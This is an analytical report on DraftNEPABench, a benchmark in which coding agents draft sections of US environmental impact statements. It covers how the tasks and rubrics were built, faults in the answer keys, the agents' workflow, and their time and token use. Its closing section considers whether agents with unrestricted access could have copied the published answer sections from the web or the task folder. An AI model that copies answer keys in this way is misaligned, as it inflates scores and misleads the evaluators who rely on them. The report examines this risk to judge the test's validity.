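# DraftNEPABench: testing AI agents on drafting federal environmental impact statements

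## What the project is and why environmental statements were chosen

DraftNEPABench is a benchmark, or standardised test, of how well AI systems write sections of US environmental impact statements. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a long public document in which a federal agency assesses how a proposed project, such as a geothermal plant or a dump for mine waste, would affect its surroundings. Agencies write these documents because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires them to study environmental effects before they act. In each of the benchmark's 102 tasks, an AI system must write one section of an EIS from instructions and a list of source documents. Graders can compare each draft with the real section, which has already been published.

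### The partners and the dates

*DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and its first results. Ten of the eleven authors work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, and the eleventh, Rohan Nuttall, works at OpenAI. At PNNL, the project is part of PermitAI, a programme that builds data, tools and tests for AI in environmental review. The Energy Department's Office of Policy supported the study. According to PNNL's *PermitAI* page, the programme's funders now also include two other Energy Department offices and the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects.

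Nineteen specialists who had all worked on EISs created the tasks and wrote the instructions and scoring criteria. Their fields included biology, geology, radiation health physics, anthropology and law. Specialists also graded a sample of the finished drafts by hand.

OpenAI (2026) says it designed the benchmark jointly with PermitAI and the specialists. The study also compared OpenAI's own product, Codex CLI, with systems from Google and Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, though the ranking doesn't look tilted in OpenAI's favour, since Anthropic's system scored highest. OpenAI still has a broader interest in the results, because every company that sells such systems to governments benefits from a finding that they are useful there.

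News coverage has confused the project's dates. According to PNNL, the joint work took place in the year before June 2026. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2026, and OpenAI announced the partnership on 26 February, claiming that the systems could cut drafting time by up to roughly 15%. On 27 May, Acharya and colleagues had a ten-minute talk and a poster at the first Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on AI and Agentic Systems in San Jose. PNNL did not issue its own news release until 29 June. Three days later, when the preprint was more than four months old, *PNNL, OpenAI Partner on DraftNEPABench to Advance Environmental Review Drafting* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the two organisations "have partnered", which makes the partnership sound new.

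A second confusion is between the benchmark and the commercial AI systems it tests. Those systems do the drafting, so an agency that wanted a draft would have to use one of them rather than DraftNEPABench. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *PNNL, OpenAI team up on AI tool for federal permitting* (2026) calls the benchmark a tool in its headline and opening lines. The mistake is understandable, because the press release behind the story is itself inconsistent. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) explains that benchmarks are like standardised tests, but it also opens by announcing "powerful new tools" and includes a picture caption that credits DraftNEPABench with refining drafts.

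Accounts differ on the number of agencies. OpenAI says 18 federal agencies, PNNL says 19 government agencies, and Edwards says 19 federal agencies. The paper lists 19 lead agencies, but one of them, Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, is a state body. That leaves 18 federal agencies, which probably explains the difference.

### What NEPA requires, and when

NEPA is a procedural law. It doesn't forbid harmful projects or require an agency to choose the least damaging option or make up for the damage. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026), a review of the evidence on how such laws affect construction, describes NEPA as requiring agencies "to think before they act". The law also covers private projects that need a federal permit, and even a small activity can bring a project under it. For example, a developer who wants to fill part of a wetland with gravel or soil may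 need a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Issuing that permit is a federal action, so NEPA applies.

How much study an agency must do depends on how large the effects are likely to be. The lowest level, the categorical exclusion, covers kinds of action that the agency has already shown don't usually have significant effects, and it requires no further environmental document. The middle level is the environmental assessment, a concise public document used when the agency expects no significant effect or doesn't know. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision that a full EIS is necessary. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which contains NEPA, reserves the EIS for actions with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the quality of the human environment".

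Most actions never reach an EIS. Zapatka (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed about 31,500 energy-related reviews in a collection of NEPA documents that PNNL assembled, and found that 91% were categorical exclusions and the other 9% were assessments and EISs. The true share of exclusions may be higher, because the collection has gaps and not every agency publishes its exclusions. DraftNEPABench therefore tests a rare and laborious kind of environmental review, and a high score on it would be little evidence that an agent can handle the routine paperwork that makes up most of the volume.

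These thresholds come from the statute as it stood in March 2026, which has since changed. President Trump signed a large permitting bill on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) describes it as the biggest overhaul of the process in decades. In a critical analysis of the October text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) argued that the bill would remove many projects from NEPA altogether and let state or tribal reviews replace the federal one. The enacted version may differ, but if it kept those provisions, agencies will write fewer EISs. The EISs behind the benchmark's tasks all follow the older rules.

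### What an EIS contains and who writes it

Suppose an agency is considering a new transmission line. The purpose and need section explains what the line is for and why it is needed. The alternatives section describes other reasonable ways to reach the same goal, perhaps a different route or an upgrade to an existing line, and always includes the option of doing nothing. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must also analyze any environmental harm from not building the line. Each alternative needs enough detail about design, activities and schedule for someone to work out its effects.

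The affected environment section then describes current conditions along the route, including wildlife, groundwater, local jobs, historic sites and the view, to provide a baseline. The environmental consequences section predicts how the line and each alternative would affect all of these, how severely and for how long. Mitigation measures are steps that would reduce the harm, such as keeping construction crews away during the nesting season. DraftNEPABench draws tasks from all five parts. Most come from the affected environment and environmental consequences sections, because purpose, alternatives and mitigation depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant want to do, which source documents alone can't establish.

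Federal staff, or contractors they direct, have historically written most EISs, but that is changing. Since 2023 the statute has required agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor, often the company seeking approval, prepare the document under the agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. Acharya and colleagues expect this practice to grow. If they are right, many of the people who use AI to draft an EIS will be applicants with a stake in the outcome, and the agency's evaluation will matter more.

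### Why the drafting is hard

The facts for one section are usually scattered across engineering specifications, field surveys, maps, environmental model output and agency manuals, which can be hundreds of pages long. For example, one of the benchmark's tasks covers land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory for an EIS on disposing of surplus plutonium. The task's source documents include a 1986 Bureau of Land Management handbook on rating how strongly a structure stands out from the landscape. A writer has to know that this method exists, apply it to the right parcels of land, and cite it. The sources also differ in quality because they come from the project's sponsor, other agencies and specially commissioned studies.

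The sections also have to agree with one another. The construction schedule in the alternatives section determines how many trucks use the road, which affects the predicted noise, air quality and traffic. If an engineer revises the schedule, several specialists must revise their pages. Acharya and colleagues list other chores: merging text from many authors, tracking versions, staying consistent with earlier documents and current regulations, keeping to page limits, and getting the citations right. Citations matter more in an EIS than in most government writing, because opponents can challenge an EIS in court and the statute requires reliable data and scientific integrity.

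The benchmark reproduces only part of this difficulty. It tests whether a system can find facts in several long documents, combine them and cite them correctly. It mostly doesn't test agreement between sections, because each task asks for a single section or part of one. The system also doesn't have to work out which documents matter, because a specialist has already listed them. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the tasks, unlike real permitting decisions, are well specified and come with the relevant context.

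### Why use an agent built for programming

A language model, such as GPT-5, is an AI system trained to predict and produce text. Used as a chatbot, it replies to questions. A coding agent is a language model with access to files, software tools and a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model uses the result to write its next command. This can repeat many times before the agent finishes. Software companies built such agents to work on large programs, where a single change may mean reading dozens of files, editing several and running tests. The study tested three agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, in 2025 versions that their makers have since replaced.

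An agent that can search a folder of program files can also search a folder of technical reports, copy out the acreage of a site, save notes, write a section to a file and reread it against its instructions. OpenAI argues that a model with a command line can work out its own general strategy for a task, whereas an older kind of system would follow rules that engineers had written by hand. Researchers had already adapted such agents to health records and data analysis.

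Acharya and colleagues give the expense of specialised agents as another reason for the project. Other teams have built such agents for legal and scientific writing, but each one takes a lot of engineering and expert time, and the quality can still disappoint. General-purpose agents can be bought off the shelf, so the study asks how far an agency could get with one. It compares these agents with a simpler setup, the retrieval baseline, in which a search pulls passages from the source documents and a model writes the draft from them.

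The analogy between code and an EIS is weakest for error checking. A faulty program will often crash or fail a test, so the agent sees the error and tries again, but a paragraph that puts a well in the wrong county produces no error message. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated source documents unless the instructions tell them to. So there was good reason to expect agents to be better at gathering and organising material than at getting every fact right.

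### Why permitting, and what earlier tests missed

Both partners want to speed up permitting, which is the purpose of PermitAI as a whole. OpenAI says slow permitting holds back energy, manufacturing and transport projects, and expects the average time to approval eventually to fall "from months to weeks". The effect of faster drafting on approval times is uncertain. Bagley concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders construction, but also that most of the cost comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves against losing in court. Some of that work is writing, which AI could make cheaper, but agencies and developers would still fear lawsuits and be tempted to add pages.

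The scientific motive was a gap in existing benchmarks. NEPA documents need both legal and scientific expertise, so the authors looked at benchmarks from each field. LegalBench, LawBench and several other legal benchmarks test whether a model can classify, understand and reason about legal material, without requiring it to write a document. CUAD and ContractNLI mainly test whether models can find clauses in contracts or answer questions about what a contract implies. CaseGen and JuDGE, both from 2025, do require models to write whole case documents, but those documents are for general court work and have little in common with environmental permitting.

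Scientific tests had a similar gap. Well-known tests such as MMLU and MATH mostly measure recall or narrow reasoning. More ambitious successors, such as SciEval and SciAssess, measure deeper skills but still don't require long documents that combine several disciplines. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory treats DraftNEPABench as the drafting part of NEPABench, PermitAI's wider set of tests, which also covers question answering and data extraction.

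In its release, PNNL attributes the gap to poor access, since most environmental documents sat in separate agency archives until PermitAI collected them in machine-readable form. That can only be part of the explanation, because EISs are public and the 102 tasks draw on just 22 of them, few enough to gather by hand. Expert time was probably harder to get. Subject experts had to write instructions and a separate scoring guide for every task, and the guides contain more than 350 criteria in total.

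## How the 102 drafting tasks were built

Acharya and colleagues began with two pilot tasks from two EISs. They then chose 20 more published EISs and took five sections, or parts of sections, from each, for a total of 102 tasks from 22 documents. They wanted a mix of agencies and projects, and the projects range from geothermal development to ecosystem restoration and mine waste disposal.

The published sections, which serve as the answer key, average 1,266 words (two or three pages) and rely on an average of six source documents. Both averages vary widely by agency. The five sections from the Federal Aviation Administration average 1,820 words, while the five from the Bureau of Land Management average 762. The Department of Commerce's sections average 11 source documents, and the Navy's average four.

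Almost every EIS supplies five tasks, so the tasks aren't independent. Five sections about the same project probably share some source documents and a house style, so an agent that handles one project's documents badly could lose marks on all five. When judging how well the results would carry over to new projects, 22, the number of EISs, is a better sample size than 102.

### Topics

Biological resources have the most tasks (14), followed by water resources (nine). Acharya and colleagues gave these topics more weight because EISs tend to cover them at length and divide them into subtopics, such as surface water and groundwater. Five topics have seven tasks each: cultural and historic resources, geology and soils, land use, noise and vibration, and socioeconomics. Air quality, traffic and waste management have six each, and the remaining environmental topics have one to five each.

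Only seven tasks come from the sections that depend most on what the agency and the applicant want. Three cover purpose and need, three cover mitigation measures and one covers alternatives. More of these tasks would mostly have tested how well agents guess those preferences, but with only one alternatives task, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about how well agents write that section.

The tasks also involve more description than prediction. Acharya and colleagues sorted 100 of them by type. Of these, 53 require only a description of present conditions, 25 require only a prediction of the project's effects, and 15 require both. Describing a site mostly means finding and arranging facts that someone has already recorded. Predicting effects takes more judgement, so a good average score could hide weaker work on the predictions.

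### Eighteen agencies or nineteen

The paper's table lists 19 lead agencies, including Hawaii's land department. Leaving Hawaii's out gives the 18 federal agencies that OpenAI counts, but leaving out the two pilots instead may also give 18. The table's counts are consistent with 20 main EISs supplying five tasks each and the two pilots coming from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy has no other task under its own name, so the 100 main tasks would have 18 lead agencies, including Hawaii's. Acharya and colleagues may have meant this second count when they wrote of 18 lead agencies in their "initial corpus". OpenAI's wording is correct only on the first count, because the second includes a state agency.

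Either figure makes the spread look wider than it is. The table lists some agencies separately from the departments they belong to, including the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (Department of Commerce), the Federal Aviation Administration (Department of Transportation) and the Forest Service (Department of Agriculture). The number of tasks also doesn't reflect how many EISs an agency writes. Fifteen of the 19 agencies have five tasks each, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission have ten each, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has six and the Energy Department has one.

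### What the agent receives

Each specialist chose a section in their own field and wrote a task instruction for the agent and a rubric for the graders. The instruction has four parts, which Acharya and colleagues illustrate with the task on land use and scenery at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

The first part, the case description, briefly states what to draft and for which project. In this example, the agent must write an affected environment section for the plutonium EIS. The second part lists the source documents for the published section, each with a web link or a file path. The agent therefore starts with roughly the same material as the original writers.

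The third part contains detailed instructions. For Los Alamos, the specialist asks for five paragraphs and tells the agent to take facts and values from the listed sources. The second paragraph must describe the general scenery, including geology and vegetation, and then what the public can see of the site, including its lights at night. The fourth part, the success criteria, is a checklist that repeats the main requirements and suggests ways to improve the draft. For this task, it includes short definitions of "land use" and "visual resources" and a map.

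Someone writing the section for the first time would have to decide, for example, whether the night lights matter, how much to write about each part of the site, and which method to use for rating the view. In the benchmark, a specialist who could consult the finished section has already made many of these decisions in the agent's instructions. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out a detailed plan, but is much weaker evidence that it could write one.

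### The Los Alamos section

The published text is in the Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program* (2023), which covers the disposal of 34 metric tons of plutonium that the country no longer needs for defence. Some of the work could take place in Technical Areas 55 and 52 of the Los Alamos site.

The first of the five paragraphs defines land use and gives the basic facts. The site covers 25,563 acres about 25 miles northwest of Santa Fe, with 47 adjoining technical areas and two more elsewhere. About 20% of it is developed, with about 8.4 million square feet of floor space in 744 permanent structures and 115 temporary or miscellaneous ones. There is no farming or housing on laboratory property, although a privately owned mobile home community lies inside the site boundary. A careless draft could easily make these last two facts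 contradict each other.

The second paragraph describes scenery. Deep canyons cut through the mesas and expose rock that ranges from reddish orange to almost white. Wildfires and deliberate tree thinning have opened up the views over the past decade. Much of the development is out of public sight for security reasons, but the lights are visible at night from as far away as Santa Fe.

The third paragraph describes Technical Area 55, which covers about 93 acres, slightly more than half of them developed, and contains the plutonium building PF-4. The nearest "offsite public receptor", meaning the nearest place outside the site where the public might feel the effects, is 1,018 metres away. The fourth paragraph describes Technical Area 52, which covers about 69 acres, has areas of juniper and pine, and lies on a road closed to the public.

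The fifth paragraph describes the view using a Bureau of Land Management method that sorts land into classes by how much human activity stands out. The developed parts of Los Alamos resemble Class IV, where activity dominates the view. Near Technical Area 55, the view north of the main road also resembles Class IV, but the view to the south is closer to Class III, where development may attract attention but the natural landscape dominates. Undeveloped land is Class II or III.

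The Department of Energy took the visual ratings in this last paragraph from a 2015 document on the same plutonium programme, so an agent with that document can find them without assessing any views itself. The department cites the 2015 document about a dozen times in the five paragraphs and the Bureau's 1986 handbook once. Much of the task is updating an older description, which is a realistic part of EIS writing and suits a system good at searching files.

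### From nine criteria to four

Graders compare the draft with the published section, score it from 1 to 5 and give reasons. A 5 means the draft is fully correct and complete, a 4 allows minor omissions or unclear points, and a 3 allows moderate ones. A 2 means the draft is incomplete or has several factual errors, and a 1 means it is missing, seriously flawed or irrelevant.

The Los Alamos rubric has nine criteria:

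| Criterion | What the grader checks | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure and organisation | All five paragraphs, in the right order | Structure |
| 2. Definitions and context | Correct definitions of land use and visual resources | Accuracy |
| 3. Site and facility data | Location, acreage, technical areas, share developed, floor space, structures, housing and farming | Accuracy |
| 4. Scenery and views | Landforms, plants, rock colours, changes in the view, what the public can see, night lights | Accuracy |
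| 5. Technical Area 55 | Acreage, development, access, land use, plants, facilities, visibility, nearest offsite receptor | Accuracy |
| 6. Technical Area 52 | Acreage, access, land use, plants, nearest offsite receptor | Accuracy |
| 7. Visual ratings | Right class for developed land, both sides of the road and undeveloped land | Accuracy |
| 8. References | Consistent citations for key facts, with figures or maps where they apply | Reference |
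| 9. Clarity, style and tone | Formal, objective and precise language, without speculation or advocacy | Clarity |

Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to only one task. To make the rubrics comparable, Acharya and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sort the criteria into four categories, shown in the last column. Structure covers whether the draft has the required components in the specified form, and clarity covers objective, formal writing. Accuracy covers the facts and details that the case needs, and reference covers correct and properly formatted citations. Six of the nine Los Alamos criteria fall under accuracy.

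If the total of more than 350 criteria counts every criterion in every rubric, the 102 tasks average only three or four each. The Los Alamos rubric would then be unusually detailed. A grader with three broad criteria has more room for personal judgement than one with nine narrow ones.

The accuracy category also doesn't separate missing information from wrong information. Criterion 5 requires eight kinds of information about Technical Area 55. A draft that leaves out several of them and a draft that gets several of them wrong could both receive a 2, because the scale puts incomplete work and factual errors at the same level. The difference is large for an agency, because a reviewer can spot a missing acreage with a checklist but has to open the source to catch a wrong one. An agency therefore can't tell from a low accuracy score how much false information to expect.

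Criterion 6 requires a draft to identify the offsite receptor nearest to Technical Area 52, but the Department of Energy's land use section doesn't give one. The distance, 1,790 metres, appears several pages later in the section on noise. If the benchmark's answer key is a copy of the land use section, an agent that reproduced it word for word would still not get full marks on this criterion. A sentence in the noise section also places the receptor northwest of a mobile home park when the park itself is probably the receptor, so an agent that copied it accurately could still mislead the reader.

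Some of the EIS's citations link to files on a PNNL website, which suggests that the laboratory helped prepare the document. The specialist who wrote this task may therefore have worked from a colleague's text or their own. That would help them know which facts matter, but it could also make the published version's choices look like the only correct ones.

### Four levels of expected effort

The specialists rated each section from 1 to 4 for the effort a person would need to draft it, considering its length, technical detail and type. Acharya and colleagues report ratings for 100 tasks, presumably all except the pilots.

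| Level | Typical sections | Tasks | Average words | Average source documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present conditions for a straightforward topic, such as noise or land use | 22 | 1,054 | 7 |
| 2 | Present conditions for biology or water; effects of a simple project on a straightforward topic | 31 | 1,225 | 8 |
| 3 | Effects where either the topic or the project is complex; simpler sections that cover both conditions and effects | 30 | 1,310 | 5 |
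| 4 | Effects where both are complex; harder combined sections; purpose and need, alternatives, mitigation | 17 | 1,557 | 6 |

The Los Alamos land use task would normally be level 1 under these rules, even though the draft needs dozens of facts, because "simple" means that an experienced specialist would find the work routine.

Acharya and colleagues take the rise in length from level 1 to level 4 as a sign that the ratings capture real differences in effort. That argument is partly circular, since the specialists used length to decide the ratings. A better check would be to time people drafting a sample of the sections. The number of source documents is highest at level 2, where writers must combine many surveys and reports to describe wildlife or water, so it doesn't rise with the level as length does.

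The paper's figures don't quite agree, either. Another table divides 100 tasks into 27 of low complexity, 51 of medium and 22 of high, but merging neighbouring levels can't produce those numbers. It also places two of the seven purpose, alternatives and mitigation tasks in the medium group, although the written rules put all such sections at level 4. The levels are good enough for a rough comparison between easy and hard work, but not for drawing firm conclusions from small differences between them. They are also a poor guide to what agents find hard, because the agents' scores held steady or rose at the higher levels.

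### Faults in the answer keys

Before using a task, the team checked that the instruction and rubric were complete and that the source documents were available. These checks wouldn't catch errors in the published sections, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that some of those sections lacked citations or contained outdated regulatory information.

A correct draft can lose marks if the published section used to grade it is out of date. Suppose an EIS from several years ago gives a pollution limit that a regulator has since tightened. An agent with web access may find and use the new limit. An AI judge comparing the draft with the published section may then lower the score because the numbers differ, even though the draft would be more useful to an agency today. Acharya and colleagues report that such mismatches led the AI judges to grade more strictly. They told the human experts to accept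 newer information where appropriate, so the experts and the AI judges applied somewhat different standards.

OpenAI found related problems when it looked into low-scoring drafts. Some apparent errors came from outdated references and weak evaluation criteria, and the partners rewrote the affected rubrics. This was sensible, but a review that starts from failures will find criteria that were too harsh and usually miss those that were too lenient, so the changes probably raised scores more than they lowered them. Any remaining outdated answers would have the opposite effect, making scores too low.

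Neither Acharya and colleagues nor OpenAI say how many tasks have these faults, so readers can't correct the published scores for them. The faults probably have little effect on the agents' ranking, because all the agents were graded against the same answer keys. The absolute scores are less reliable. An average of 3.5, for example, depends on the quality of the answer keys as well as the drafts, and nobody has measured how a new draft by a specialist would score under the same rubrics.

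These problems will grow as the law changes. The permitting act of December 2026 may make more of the regulatory material in the older EISs out of date, though it won't affect descriptions of rocks or wildlife. Anyone who runs the benchmark later will need to recheck the rubrics or tell the agents which date to write for.

### The public release

PNNL has released the tasks on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Users must log in, share their contact details and accept the conditions before downloading the files. The licence lets them modify and redistribute the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer.

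According to the dataset description by Acharya and colleagues, a standard task is a folder with three Word documents: the instruction, the rubric and the published section. A subfolder holds the source documents, usually as PDFs. A separate metadata file lists each task's agency, EIS title, section type, difficulty rating, number of source documents and published section length. Users can, for example, select all the water tasks or compare short sections with long ones.

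Some tasks form a held-out set, for which PNNL doesn't supply the published section. The dataset's description doesn't give their number. Benchmarks commonly withhold answers to keep them out of training data, because a model can reproduce a memorised text without doing the task. Withholding gives little protection here, because the published sections come from public EISs and the metadata file includes the EIS title and the type of section even for held-out tasks. A developer could look up most of the answers in minutes, an agent with web access might come across them while drafting, and a language model may already have been trained on the whole EIS. Stronger protection would require sections from EISs that agencies haven't yet published.

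The held-out set also makes grading harder for outside researchers, because the grading method compares each draft with the published section. They would have to find that section themselves or grade from the rubric alone, and their scores might then not be comparable with the original ones.

The code is on GitHub, in the DraftNEPABench folder of the pnnl/PermitAI repository, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also references in its slides on the programme. The code includes scripts for running the three coding agents and the retrieval baseline, scripts for grading the drafts with AI judges, and notebooks for analysing the results. Another team could use these to test newer models on the same tasks.

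PNNL has released two datasets with similar names, and users who want the 102 drafting tasks need DraftNEPABench. It is part of the wider NEPABench suite, but the dataset described in *NEPABench* (Acharya, Meyur and colleagues, 2026) does not include the drafting tasks and has nine others, such as sorting public comments and answering questions about EISs.

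## How the agents and the simpler systems write a draft

Acharya and colleagues had the three coding agents and three retrieval baselines attempt every task. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, each of the six systems wrote five drafts per task, for 510 drafts per system and 3,060 in total.

### The agents and their models

Each agent in the study is a program that runs a language model made by the same company. Codex CLI ran GPT-5, Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was on its "high reasoning" setting, which makes it do more reasoning before it acts or answers. The paper doesn't mention a similar setting for the other two models.

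All three agents received the same instructions and had unrestricted access. Coding agents normally ask a person's permission before they run certain commands, and the person's replies can steer the work. Acharya and colleagues removed these requests so that each agent would work from start to finish without human help.

This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but an agency would probably work differently. A specialist could read the first draft, point out that the agent has described the wrong canyon, and ask for another version. OpenAI expects agents to do better with this kind of feedback than they did on the benchmark. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

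### The eight steps

Besides the specialist's task instruction, an agent gets general instructions and wrap-up instructions. The general instructions list eight steps and are the same for all tasks. The wrap-up instructions cover how to check its work and produce the final files.

In the first step, the agent sets up its working folder and reads the task instruction, such as the one for Los Alamos.

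The second step is to write a plan. The agent also keeps a scratchpad, a file where it records its thoughts and what it has done. These files help because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and several long reports can fill it. If the agent has noted that Technical Area 55 covers about 93 acres, and where it found the figure, it can look up the note later without rereading the report. A human reviewer can also use the scratchpad to follow the work, but it is the agent's own account and may leave things out.

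In the third step, the agent converts the PDFs to plain text, which it can search with simple commands. Conversion can jumble a table's columns, so the agent may copy a number from the wrong row even when it has found the right page. Some sources are web links, which the agent opens with a browsing tool.

In the fourth step, the agent explores the sources. It might search for "Class IV", one of the visual ratings, and read the pages around each match. If those pages refer to another report, the agent can open that report next. If a search finds nothing, it can try different words.

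The fifth step is to extract figures. The Los Alamos instruction calls for a reference map, so an agent that worked only with text would miss part of the task.

The agent writes the section in the sixth step and checks its quality and completeness in the seventh. If a paragraph on Technical Area 52 is missing, the agent can return to the sources and add it. The agent's instructions don't include the graders' rubric, but the success criteria cover many of the same points. The check is probably better at catching missing material than wrong facts, because a model that misreads a table while drafting may misread it again while checking.

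In the eighth step, the agent organises its files and saves the section as Markdown and HTML. Markdown is plain text with simple symbols for headings and tables, which suits an AI judge. HTML is the format of web pages, so a person can read the draft in a browser. OpenAI suggests that agents could also build interactive charts to help reviewers check a document, but the benchmark's four scoring categories don't cover such charts.

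Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compares how an agent refines its draft to how a human analyst works. The order of work is similar, but the researchers set it, and the agents chose which searches to run and which pages to read within it. The results therefore give only limited support to OpenAI's argument that a model with a command line can work out its own general strategy.

### The retrieval baseline

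The baselines used the same three models without the agent programs. The source documents for a task can be too long for a model's context window, so Acharya and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search selects passages for the model to read.

The search uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model produced an embedding for each passage in the PDFs, and a database stored them. To run a search, the system turns the query into an embedding and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. A query about lights at night can therefore find a passage about "nocturnal illumination", even though the two share no important words.

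The system first splits the detailed instructions in the task into separate queries, but an instruction can be vague on its own. One of the Los Alamos instructions is about what the public can see of "the facility", without naming it. A search for those words could return passages about any of the sites in the plutonium programme.

To fix this, a language model rewrites the instructions as up to 20 queries that make sense on their own. In this example, a good rewrite would name Los Alamos National Laboratory and ask how far away its lights are visible. The system searches with both the original and the rewritten queries and keeps the closest passages. The paper doesn't give the number of passages kept, which matters because too few would leave out facts and too many could make the relevant facts hard to find.

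Some instructions also make poor queries. "Structure the section into five paragraphs" is useful to a writer, but no passage in a source document is relevant to it. The search would still return the nearest passages, which would take up space. Rewriting may remove some of these queries, but the system also searches with the originals.

Finally, the model receives the passages and the full task instruction and writes the section in a single response. The prompt includes instructions to meet the success criteria, check them, and include references, but any checking has to happen within that response.

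According to the prompt, the model should use the web addresses in the task instruction if the search has supplied no passages. This is odd because Acharya and colleagues don't mention giving the baseline models a browser, and a model without one can't open a web address. It would have to write from memory or guess. The database also covered only PDFs, so the baseline may have lacked any source that was available only as a web page, which an agent could have opened.

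### What the comparison measures

The baseline's main weakness is that it can't search again based on what it finds. Suppose the search returns the acreage of Technical Area 52 but misses the sentence saying the road is closed to the public. An agent can notice the gap and search again, but the baseline model has to leave the fact out or make something up. The search also returns passages without the text around them. A sentence that gives an area of "about 69 acres" is much less useful if the heading that names the area is in a different passage. The search covers only text, so it won't return the map.

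The agents scored well above the baselines, but the comparison can't show which of their advantages was responsible. They could read whole documents, search the web, extract figures, keep notes and revise, and they had a detailed procedure to follow. Acharya and colleagues attribute the agents' better organisation and use of references to planning and repeated refinement. That is reasonable, but access to more material could also explain some of the improvement.

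Separating these causes would require more tests, such as running an agent without web access or letting a baseline search a second time. It would also be useful to give a model the complete source documents and no search. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in about a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), probably enough for some of the tasks. The study reports none of these tests.

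The paper calls its baseline "vanilla", meaning a plain version of the method. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory claims more broadly on its website that agents significantly improve on "standard methods". But many retrieval systems search in several rounds or use a second model to sort the results, and the study doesn't show that agents would beat those systems by as much.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the program that runs it. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the baseline, yet Claude Code scored higher than Codex CLI, which runs GPT-5. Claude Code may be a better program for this work, or its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may be better at using tools. Running all three models in the same program would help settle this. An agency choosing between finished products wouldn't need to know the cause, but it would need results for the versions on sale now.

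### Time and tokens

Acharya and colleagues measured how long each agent took to complete a task and how many tokens it used. The number after each ± sign shows how much the runs varied and is presumably the standard deviation.

| Agent | Minutes per task | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 7.69 ± 4.86 | 1.27 ± 0.81 |
| Claude Code | 12.39 ± 4.75 | 2.40 ± 0.99 |
| Gemini CLI | 13.66 ± 27.14 | 6.60 ± 11.77 |

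An average-length section contains fewer than 2,000 tokens, so the draft accounts for very little of the total. Most of the tokens come from reading and intermediate work. Agent programs generally send the model a record of the work so far at every step, so the same page of a report can count many times.

Codex CLI was the fastest and used the fewest tokens. Claude Code took about 60% longer and used nearly twice as many tokens, but its running time varied less relative to its average.

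Gemini CLI's averages are harder to interpret. The spread in its running time is about twice the average, and since no run can take less than zero minutes, a few very long runs must have pulled the average up. A typical run may have been much shorter than 13.66 minutes, perhaps shorter than a typical Claude Code run, so the median would have been more informative. The paper doesn't explain the long runs, though an agent can easily waste time repeating a failing command or rereading a large file. The AI judges also gave Gemini CLI the lowest scores of the three agents, so using more tokens didn't lead to better drafts.

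Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, because companies charge different prices and often charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The paper gives no costs in dollars. The times cover only the agent's work, not the hours a specialist spends writing the instruction and checking the draft.

The paper reports no time or token figures for the baselines. A baseline draft needs only a few calls to a model, so it almost certainly uses far fewer tokens than an agent's draft. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from more computation, and a fairer test would give both methods the same amount.

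### Could the agents have found the answers?

Because the 22 EISs were already public and the agents could search the web, an agent could have found the section it was supposed to write. The Los Alamos instruction names the final EIS for the Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program, so an agent could easily come across the published section without looking for it, just by searching for background on the project, which is a sensible way to start.

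Acharya and colleagues don't describe blocking the agents from the published EISs or checking whether the agents opened them. The simplified instructions in the paper don't forbid opening them, although the full instructions might. Another team could look for restrictions in the benchmark's public scripts, but the scripts alone wouldn't show which pages the agents visited in the original runs.

An agent might also find the answer without going online. In the dataset released by Acharya and colleagues, the published section is usually in the same folder as the task instruction, and users are supposed to put this folder inside the benchmark's directory before running the agents. Unless the scripts move or hide the answer, an agent with unrestricted access could open it. The original runs may have been set up differently, but the dataset's description doesn't cover this.

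Leakage is therefore possible, but there is no direct evidence that it happened. Widespread copying seems unlikely, because even Claude Code averaged only 3.47 out of 5 for accuracy, and an agent that regularly copied the published section should have scored much closer to 5. But an average can't rule out that agents copied on a few tasks or took a few missing numbers from the published version.

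Other benchmarks have had this problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. On one older benchmark, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions through its searches. Across six benchmarks, the researchers estimated that leakage raised scores by up to 4%. That figure may not carry over to DraftNEPABench, because a leaked EIS section contains nearly every fact that the graders look for, while a leaked medical answer helps with only one question, which the agent might have got right anyway.

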